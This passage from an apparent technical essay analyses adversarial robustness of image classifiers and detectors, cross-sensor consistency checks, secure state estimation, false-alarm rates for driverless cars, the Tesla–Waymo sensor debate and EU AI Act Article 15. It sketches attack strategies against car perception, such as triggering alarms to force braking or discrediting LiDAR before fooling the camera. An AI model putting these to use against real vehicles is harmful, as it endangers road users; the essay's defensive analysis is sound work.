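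Computing time does matter for some tasks. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task that has a very robust classifier, but no efficient method can learn it, under a standard cryptographic assumption. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes other tasks for which every robust classifier is too slow to use. Tramèr regards such tasks as unnatural and points out that people easily recognise slightly altered photographs.

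Results for defences with a mathematical guarantee give some independent support for the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr found that the best guaranteed classifier had a robust accuracy of 39 per cent at a pixel budget of 4, and a guaranteed detector had 37 per cent at a budget of 8. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier had 33 per cent and the detector 32 per cent.

### Robust accuracy today

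*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened classifiers tested with a standard set of strong attacks. The table gives the most robust model for each dataset.

| Dataset | Largest change to any pixel (of 255) | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 8 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 8 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
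| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, 74.97 per cent, with 95.76 per cent accuracy on unaltered images.

Most of Tramèr's comparisons that can be checked against these figures still hold. One detector implied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 81 per cent robust accuracy at a budget of 10, and another implied 76 per cent on ImageNet at a budget of 5. Both exceed the best current results at smaller budgets. But a third detector implied 68 per cent on ImageNet at a budget of 1, which is now plausible because the best model's accuracy at that budget must lie between 62 and 79 per cent.

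The same test applies to a disagreement alarm. Many of the transfer experiments on ImageNet used a budget of 16. If a pair of models were robust to all attacks within that budget on 80 per cent of images, the theorem would imply a classifier with 80 per cent robust accuracy at a budget of 8. The best known model reaches only 62 per cent at a budget of 4, so a result like that would most likely mean that nobody had yet tried the right attack.

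Applying the converse to the best CIFAR-10 model gives a detector that is robust at a budget of 16 on about 75 per cent of images. But the model labels 93.6 per cent of genuine images correctly, so the detector would falsely blank at least 18 per cent of them.

### How much rejection helps

Tramèr's definition counts rejecting an altered input as a success, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that rejection often has harmful consequences. They tested a published detector for handwritten digits whose robust accuracy with detection was 75.5 per cent. For 99.3 per cent of the test images, it rejected at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than 2 per cent of its range. An attacker could therefore make the detector reject almost any image.

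Suppose the designer requires correct labels, with no rejection, for changes up to a fraction α of the budget ε. For tasks with two labels, the bound that Chen and colleagues proved then implies that the designer needs a classifier robust to

$$\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\varepsilon.$$

With α = 0 this is Tramèr's ε/2. With α = ½ it is three quarters of ε, and with α = 1 rejection brings no advantage. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues rejected images close to a boundary and allowed false blanking of 5 per cent of correctly classified images. Robust accuracy with detection was 57 per cent at a budget of 8, compared with 50 per cent when they rejected images on which the model had low confidence.

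A defender can gain more by adjusting the model to the inputs it must classify. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a model on the unlabelled test images, including altered ones, and then rejected images near the model's decision boundaries. The model reached 73.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, compared with 66.6 per cent for the best ordinary classifier at the time. Palumbo and colleagues used Tramèr's theorem to check that the result was plausible. Ordinary classifiers have since passed that score, and a car could hardly retrain its model before reacting to each new image.

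*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) avoids the slow search by comparing detection with mitigation, in which the defender has to answer correctly or flag the input. For classification, a defender who can do one can do the other with few extra resources, whatever the size of the attacker's change. To detect adversarial inputs using mitigation, the defender flags any input that the mitigating procedure and the original model label differently, which amounts to a disagreement alarm. But the mitigating procedure must already be reliable on its own. It may also flag inputs instead of answering, so the result doesn't give a fast version of Tramèr's classifier, which always has to answer.

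The equivalence fails for tasks with many correct outputs. Two vision-language models may describe the same photograph in different but equally accurate words, so an alarm that required identical text would reject nearly every genuine image.

### When the attacker controls only one sensor

Two models that read the same image both receive the attacker's changes, but a second sensor may record something the attacker can't change. Tramèr does not discuss this case, but his theorem covers it. The argument below is derived from the theorem and is not a published finding.

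Write the input as $x = (x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ is the camera image and $x_2$ is the second sensor's data, and let the attacker change only $x_1$. A suitable distance is

$$d(x,x') = \|x_1 - x_1'\| + M\,\mathbb{1}\{x_2 \neq x_2'\}, \qquad M > \varepsilon.$$

This distance is a metric, and any change to $x_2$ exceeds the budget. A cross-sensor check robust to image changes of size ε therefore implies a classifier that uses both sensors and is robust to image changes of size ε/2. When the check rejects an input, the classifier keeps $x_2$ fixed and searches for a similar image that the check accepts when paired with $x_2$.

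If $x_2$ alone determines the label, such a classifier is unsurprising, because it can ignore the image and use the second sensor without a computationally heavy search. In the number example, suppose we add a second measurement that is always close to 0 for class A and to 10 for class B, and accept an input only if the two numbers differ by at most 2. If the attacker moves $x_1$ from 0 to 10, the check still rejects the input because $x_2$ has stayed near 0. A very good detection rate is credible in this case.

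If $x_2$ carries no information about the label, as with LiDAR data on round speed-limit plates, detection is again nearly as hard as classification. One could fix $x_2$ at some value and obtain an equally robust classifier that uses only the image, so the check can't be much better than the best image classifiers.

The limit is exact for an attacker who can replace the whole image. Suppose 60 per cent of the signs on such plates show a speed limit of 30 and 40 per cent show 80. If the attacker replaces the image of a 30 sign with that of an 80 sign, the two sensors supply exactly the data that a real 80 sign would produce. The check must either accept the false sign or reject real 80 signs too. It can be robust on at most 60 per cent of signs, which is also the accuracy of always guessing 30 from the LiDAR data alone. In general, if an attacker can change $x_1$ without limit, no check can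 be robust on a larger share of inputs than could be labelled correctly from $x_2$ alone.

Many pairs of sensors fall between these extremes. LiDAR may show that a sign is not a stop sign, but not which speed limit it gives. The image model then only has to be robust among the remaining labels. This seems to help, since robust accuracy was 75 per cent with 10 labels and 45 per cent with 100, although CIFAR-100 also has fewer training images for each label.

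### Attacks and costs outside the theorem

Robust risk counts every harmful change within the budget, even if no attacker could find it. An attacker without white-box access may fail to find some of these changes. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) considers a model on a server that attackers can only query and that may decline to answer. Its security guarantee depends on attackers having limited computing time. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a learning problem in which attackers with limited computing time find small harmful changes much less often than unlimited attackers would. Keeping the second model secret could therefore help more than the theorem suggests, but the high transfer rates between image models make secrecy a weak defence by itself.

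Many physical attacks also fall outside the theorem. A sticker changes one connected area of the image, and the size of that area is not a metric. In a row of 100 pixels, one patch might cover the first five and another the last five. Each patch is five pixels wide, but a single patch covering both would have to be 100 pixels wide, so the triangle inequality fails and the proof no longer applies. The number of altered pixels is a metric, but using it assumes that the attacker can scatter changes over the whole image, and a sticker doesn't allow that. The attacker may also be limited in what he can print or where he can stand.

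Finally, the theorem ignores running time. A fast detector can be useful even if the classifier it implies would take too long to run. For example, Tramèr notes that the guaranteed detector with 37 per cent robust accuracy is efficient enough to run, and is nearly as robust as the slow detector that his converse result would give from the best guaranteed classifier.

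## What to do when the channels disagree

When the channels disagree, a sidelobe blanker always discards the main channel's output. This works because the disagreement has one likely cause, a signal from the side, so the radar doesn't have to determine which channel is wrong. A mistake also loses little data. Farina's chapter on resisting jamming in Skolnik's *Radar Handbook* (1990) describes a design in which one false alarm discards the output for one interval of distance from one pulse.

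If a car's camera model reports a pedestrian and its radar doesn't, an attacker may have fooled the model, or the radar may have missed a real person. A car that discards the pedestrian, as a blanker would, may drive into someone. It could instead fall back on the sensor that its designers trust more, but an attacker then knows which sensor to target. With a third channel, it could go with the majority. It could also slow down or stop, though stopping is only fairly safe in a car park, dangerous on a motorway and impossible for an aircraft in flight. It could ask a remote operator, but at 20 metres per second a car travels 100 m while the operator spends five seconds looking at the scene, so this mostly helps once the car has stopped.

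Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating how reliable each sensor currently is and relying less on a degraded one. This helps with a dirty lens, which visibly blurs the image, but is less useful against an adversarial sticker, because the image stays sharp and the model may assign high confidence to its wrong answer.

### Noticing a conflict and resolving it

Suppose several channels measure the same distance directly and without noise, and an attacker controls at most $q$ of them. With $q+1$ channels, at least one is genuine and gives the correct distance. Any false value therefore causes a disagreement that the system detects, and if all the channels agree, their common value is correct.

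If an attacker can alter up to $q$ channels, recovering the true value takes $2q+1$. At least $q+1$ of them are then genuine and report the same distance, while at most $q$ can support a false one, so the majority is right. With only $2q$ channels, the attacker can produce a tie. For example, if $q=1$ and the two channels report 40 m and 48 m, the object could be at 40 m with the second channel altered, or at 48 m with the first altered. Both cases produce the same two readings, so no calculation on them can determine which distance is true.

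When two channels disagree, the designer can still choose a sensible rule if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If a car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide a real obstacle but only one sensor to create a false one. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, false obstacles are harder to create but real ones are easier to hide.

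Control engineers study a more general version of the problem, called secure state estimation. The state is the set of numbers that describes a system at a given moment, such as a car's position and speed. Each sensor may measure only part of the state, so the defender combines readings over time with a model of how the state changes. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) gives the condition for exact recovery in linear systems without noise. The defender can recover the state despite $k$ attacked sensors if and only if, after any $2k$ sensors are removed, the rest still determine the state.

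The factor of two comes from the same kind of tie. Suppose that, without some set of $2k$ sensors, the rest would give identical readings for two different states. An attacker can make half of those $2k$ sensors report what they would in the state the car isn't in. The defender then can't tell which state is real, because either half could be the one under attack. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) uses this argument for a class of nonlinear systems. Detecting an attack on $q$ sensors requires that the state can still be determined after losing any $q$ sensors, while finding a trustworthy set requires that it can be determined after losing any $2q$. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) gives a similar condition that also requires more than twice as many sensors as the attacker controls.

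*On Redundant Observability* (2018) proves that recovering the state of a linear system with $q$ attacked sensors is equivalent to correcting $q$ errors in a code. The three-bit code in the previous section, which detects two errors but corrects only one, is the simplest example. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) points out that recovering the state also reveals the attack, because the true state and the system's model determine what each sensor should have reported.

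Even if an attacker controls only $q$ of $2q+1$ sensors, a system may be unable to tell which readings are right when the sensors measure different things. For example, a car might have two position sensors and a speedometer, with an attacker controlling one of the three. One position sensor reads 40 m, the other reads 48 m, and both readings change at the rate the speedometer shows. The car can't tell which position is right, because removing both position sensors leaves only the speedometer, and speed alone doesn't determine position.

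The same reasoning applies to road signs. A car with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar has three channels for the distance to an obstacle, but normally only one for the number on a speed-limit sign. A map with stored speed limits would provide a second channel. The car could then detect a sign that conflicts with the map, but the sign might be spoofed or might show a temporary limit at roadworks.

### What noise and shared faults change

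Noise makes genuine sensors disagree even when nobody is attacking. Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with three sensors that measure the same slowly changing number, one of them under attack. The two genuine sensors would match exactly without noise, which would identify the false one, but noise makes all three readings differ.

Mishra and colleagues therefore look for a pair of sensors that remain consistent over time. For each pair, they run a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate with each new measurement, weighting the measurement by its expected error. They then test whether the pair's readings stay as close to that estimate as expected from noise alone. The chosen pair may include the attacked sensor, but only if the attack has hardly increased the average error. With enough data, the estimate is almost as accurate as one from the worst pair of genuine sensors. No method can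 guarantee better, because the attacker can make the attacked sensor report zero, leaving the defender with only the other two.

This guarantee assumes that the attacker keeps to the same sensors throughout and that the measurement period is long enough, but a car may have less than a second to react. The search also grows quickly. With 20 sensors and up to five under attack, there are 15,504 sets of 15, so Mishra and colleagues use a logic solver to avoid testing them all.

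A car that needs an answer at once can use the median of three distance readings, although this doesn't identify the false sensor. If the attacker controls one sensor, the median can't fall outside the range of the two genuine readings. Suppose each genuine sensor has a typical error of 2 m and the attacker reports a distance far larger than either genuine reading. The median is then the larger of the two genuine readings, which is on average 1.1 m too high. The mean of all three would be on average 10 m too high if the attacker reported a distance 30 m beyond the real one.

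Shared faults are a more serious problem for voting because they undermine the assumption that the attacker controls only $q$ channels. The joint attack on four convolutional networks described earlier fooled all four at once on nearly every image. Changing an image changes the input to every model that uses it, so adding models raises $q$ along with the total and may only increase the majority for the wrong label.

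Ordinary errors have the same effect on a smaller scale. If three models are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. If all three make a tenth of their errors together, that figure rises to about 0.12 per cent.

A vote among different sensors can also give the wrong result. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the driverless-taxi company Waymo, said in a 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint that in dense fog a radar can clearly detect cars that are invisible to the camera. Fog also degrades LiDAR, by an amount that depends on droplet size. If the LiDAR also misses the car, a majority vote rejects the radar, even though it is the only sensor that is correct.

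### How many false alarms a car can afford

A check that compares 10 frames a second makes 36,000 comparisons an hour. A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per frame would therefore produce 36 false alarms an hour, and a rate of one in a million would produce one about every 28 hours. Dolgov put Waymo's fleet at about 3,000 cars. The table shows how many false alarms a fleet of that size would have at these rates with every car on the road.

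| False alarm rate per frame | One car | 3,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36 an hour | 108,000 an hour |
| 0.001% | 1 every 2.8 hours | 1,080 an hour |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 every 28 hours | 108 an hour |

If each alarm occupied a remote operator for one minute, the highest rate would keep 1,800 operators busy and the lowest about two. So asking a person is practical only if the check is very reliable.

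Even then, nearly all alarms would be false. Suppose a car meets a real attack once in 10,000 hours of driving, which is probably a large overestimate for most places. At a false alarm rate of one in a million, it would have 360 false alarms for every attack. Passengers and other drivers must therefore be able to tolerate the car's response 360 times when there is no attack. Radar engineers measure this kind of penalty directly. Farina's chapter lists a detection loss, which is how much stronger a target's signal must be for a radar with a blanker to detect it as often as a radar without one.

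Requiring several alarms in a row would make false alarms rare if errors in different frames were independent. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per frame would then produce two in a row about once in 28 hours of continuous driving, and three in a row about once in three years. Waiting for the third frame takes only 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 m.

But errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent. LiDAR, for example, can miss the same traffic cone repeatedly. Suppose that after a false alarm in one frame, the next frame has a 50 per cent chance of another. The 36 false alarms an hour then come in about 18 runs, and a quarter of those runs last at least three frames. The car would respond to a false alarm four or five times an hour instead of once in three years.

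The delay also grows if the check misses many attacked frames. A check that catches 90 per cent of attacked frames needs an average of about four frames to produce three alarms in a row. One that catches half needs an average of 14 frames, during which the car travels 28 m.

An attacker who knows the rule can also work around it. Sahu and colleagues badly disrupted a simulated driving program by blurring only one image in eleven. A rule that requires two consecutive alarms would never respond to that attack, even if the check caught every blurred image. A more flexible rule could respond to any three alarms within ten frames. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.1 per cent of frames, this rule would respond falsely about once in 770 hours. It would catch an attacker who alters every third image, but would still miss the attack on one image in eleven.

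A system can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. After one alarm, a car might just ease off the accelerator. Slowing at 1 m/s² for half a second is barely noticeable and gives the sensors more time. The car would brake harder only if the disagreement continued and there was something in its path. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but a persistent attacker can still force the car to brake harder.

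### Provoking the alarm on purpose

If a check discards data or stops a vehicle, an attacker can benefit just by triggering it. In the earlier radar design case, continuous noise entering through a sidelobe made the blanker discard a fairly strong target about 76 per cent of the time.

The share of real echoes lost to blanking depends on how much of the time the interference is present. If the radar blanks every distance interval that contains a false pulse, it loses about 1 per cent of real echoes when false pulses fill 1 per cent of the intervals, and half when they fill half. Farina's chapter assigns noise-like interference and interference with a high duty cycle (on for much of the time) to sidelobe cancellation, which fits Yan and colleagues' advice to blank only pulsed interference.

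The blanker in the patent *Improved radar receiver system* removes only the leading edge of continuous noise. Once the canceller has adjusted, the blanker acts only on pulses stronger than the noise.

Continuous interference also harms radars in other ways. In US government tests, radars began to lose targets when communication signals had a duty cycle above about 1 to 3 per cent, even when those signals were only a tenth to a quarter as strong as the receiver's own noise (NTIA, 2006). The same radars coped well with briefer pulses.

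When the interference is brief, blanking can sacrifice very little sensitivity. *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations in recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico. Several strong radars on the island interfered with the telescope. The observatory had a small dedicated antenna and receiver that detected the radar pulses, and SETI@home replaced the telescope's data with random noise while a pulse was present. A second program searched the telescope's data for five known radar patterns and blanked them in the same way. Blanking reduced the search's sensitivity by only about 2.5 per cent.

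This setup is much like a sidelobe blanker, with a modest second antenna used to check the signals from a much better one, but the conditions were easier. The radars transmitted in short, predictable pulses, and nobody was trying to make the project discard its data. Losing a fraction of a second of data also did no harm, because most signals of interest would have lasted longer.

A car is in a much worse position. In the tests by Hallyburton and colleagues, three of the four fusion programs rejected nearly all false cars on an empty road, because the camera showed nothing there. If the car braked whenever a consistency check found an unmatched object, many of these failed attacks would succeed in stopping it. The attacker would need no matching camera image and no real car in line with the false points, so the check would make it easier to block a road or cause a rear-end collision.

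Falling back on one sensor creates another vulnerability. An attacker could send obviously false points to the LiDAR until the car stops using it, then use a printed pattern that fools only the camera model. Neither step requires the two sensors to agree. Designers can make this attack harder by still using the distrusted sensor for some decisions. For instance, the car might ignore the LiDAR when deciding whether to speed up, but still brake for a large object that the LiDAR detects directly ahead.

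### The dispute between Tesla and Waymo

One of Tesla's arguments for relying on cameras in its driver-assistance and driverless systems is that different sensors can disagree. In August 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that LiDAR and radar make cars less safe because of "sensor contention", and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Electrek, 2025). Tesla had stopped fitting radar in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022 (Electrek, 2026).

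Musk is right that two disagreeing channels don't show which one is wrong. Any rule for choosing between them can fail, and every additional sensor adds false alarms and another target for an attacker. Cameras have to work well anyway, since only they can read signs and traffic lights. Cost is another argument for using fewer sensors. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* notes that serving the American taxi market would take millions of vehicles, so a much cheaper car could spread much faster and bring any safety benefits to more people.

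However, removing the radar doesn't make the camera model more accurate. If the model reports an empty road when there is a lorry ahead, a car with only cameras has no conflict to resolve, but it is also less likely to detect the mistake. In the earlier count, it has gone from $q+1$ channels to $q$. Comparing images from overlapping cameras can still reveal a fault in one lens, but an adversarial sticker appears in all of them.

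Musk also wrote that Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways because of sensor contention. Waymo (2026) reports that by February 2026 its cars were operating on a growing network of freeways.

Waymo's answer to Musk's question is that its system doesn't have to choose between its cameras, LiDAR and radar. In the Cheeky Pint interview, Dolgov said that a separate network encodes each sensor's data, and the system combines the encodings into one estimate of the scene instead of making an estimate from each sensor and comparing them. This lets the system use weak evidence from each sensor before it decides whether an object is there.

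His best example is a pedestrian hidden behind a bus in San Francisco. The cameras showed nothing useful and radar could not penetrate the metal, but a few LiDAR pulses passed under the bus and returned faint reflections from the person's moving feet. The system inferred that someone was there and slowed down before the pedestrian emerged. A majority vote among the three sensors would probably have rejected the LiDAR detection.

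Dolgov accepts that cameras are a reasonable choice for a car that only has to match human drivers or assist them. But Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* reports his argument that, with weaker sensing, safety stops improving too early for a car meant to be much safer than a person. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, makes a similar point in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that AI can't make up for information the sensors never recorded. Dolgov also said that a decent car radar now sells for tens of dollars and that LiDAR prices are following the same trend.

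Waymo's statements are less consistent on whether one sensor backs up another. Dolgov says that the sensor types are "not backups to each other", but Waymo's February 2026 post says that LiDAR and radar provide "the necessary redundancy" when a camera's view is limited. Both can be true if the sensors normally work together and the system still copes when one is degraded. Whether it copes depends on how it was trained. Several of the published fusion programs discussed earlier relied so heavily on the camera that a blurred image ruined their output even though the other sensor was working normally. Those tests did not include Waymo's system.

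Neither company's case is mainly about attackers. Waymo's examples concern fog, glare and hidden pedestrians, and combining the sensors early doesn't by itself flag a spoofed one. Dolgov says the system also represents objects and roads explicitly, which allows further safety checks while the car is driving, but he doesn't describe those checks. The safety records don't settle the question either. Thirumalai told Fortune (2025) that a statistical comparison with other companies was impossible because they don't publish comparable safety figures.

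Waymo has the stronger argument on resisting attacks, at least in principle. A car with several sensor types can be designed to notice when they conflict and to respond mildly. Musk's objection is a good reason not to let a crude comparison control the brakes, but it does little to justify discarding the data.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers the robustness and security of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many uses in biometric identification and critical infrastructure. It requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

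The article doesn't require a second sensor or model, set a false alarm rate, or specify what a system should do when its channels disagree. A face recognition system could meet part of the duty by using a depth camera as a second channel, but a hardened classifier with no second channel might also do so.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to most cars. The Act leaves vehicles under the EU's existing approval rules and requires the European Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it adds to those rules. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, which include most of the radars that need sidelobe blanking against jammers. For the systems it covers, the original starting dates were August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December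 2027 and August 2028, respectively.
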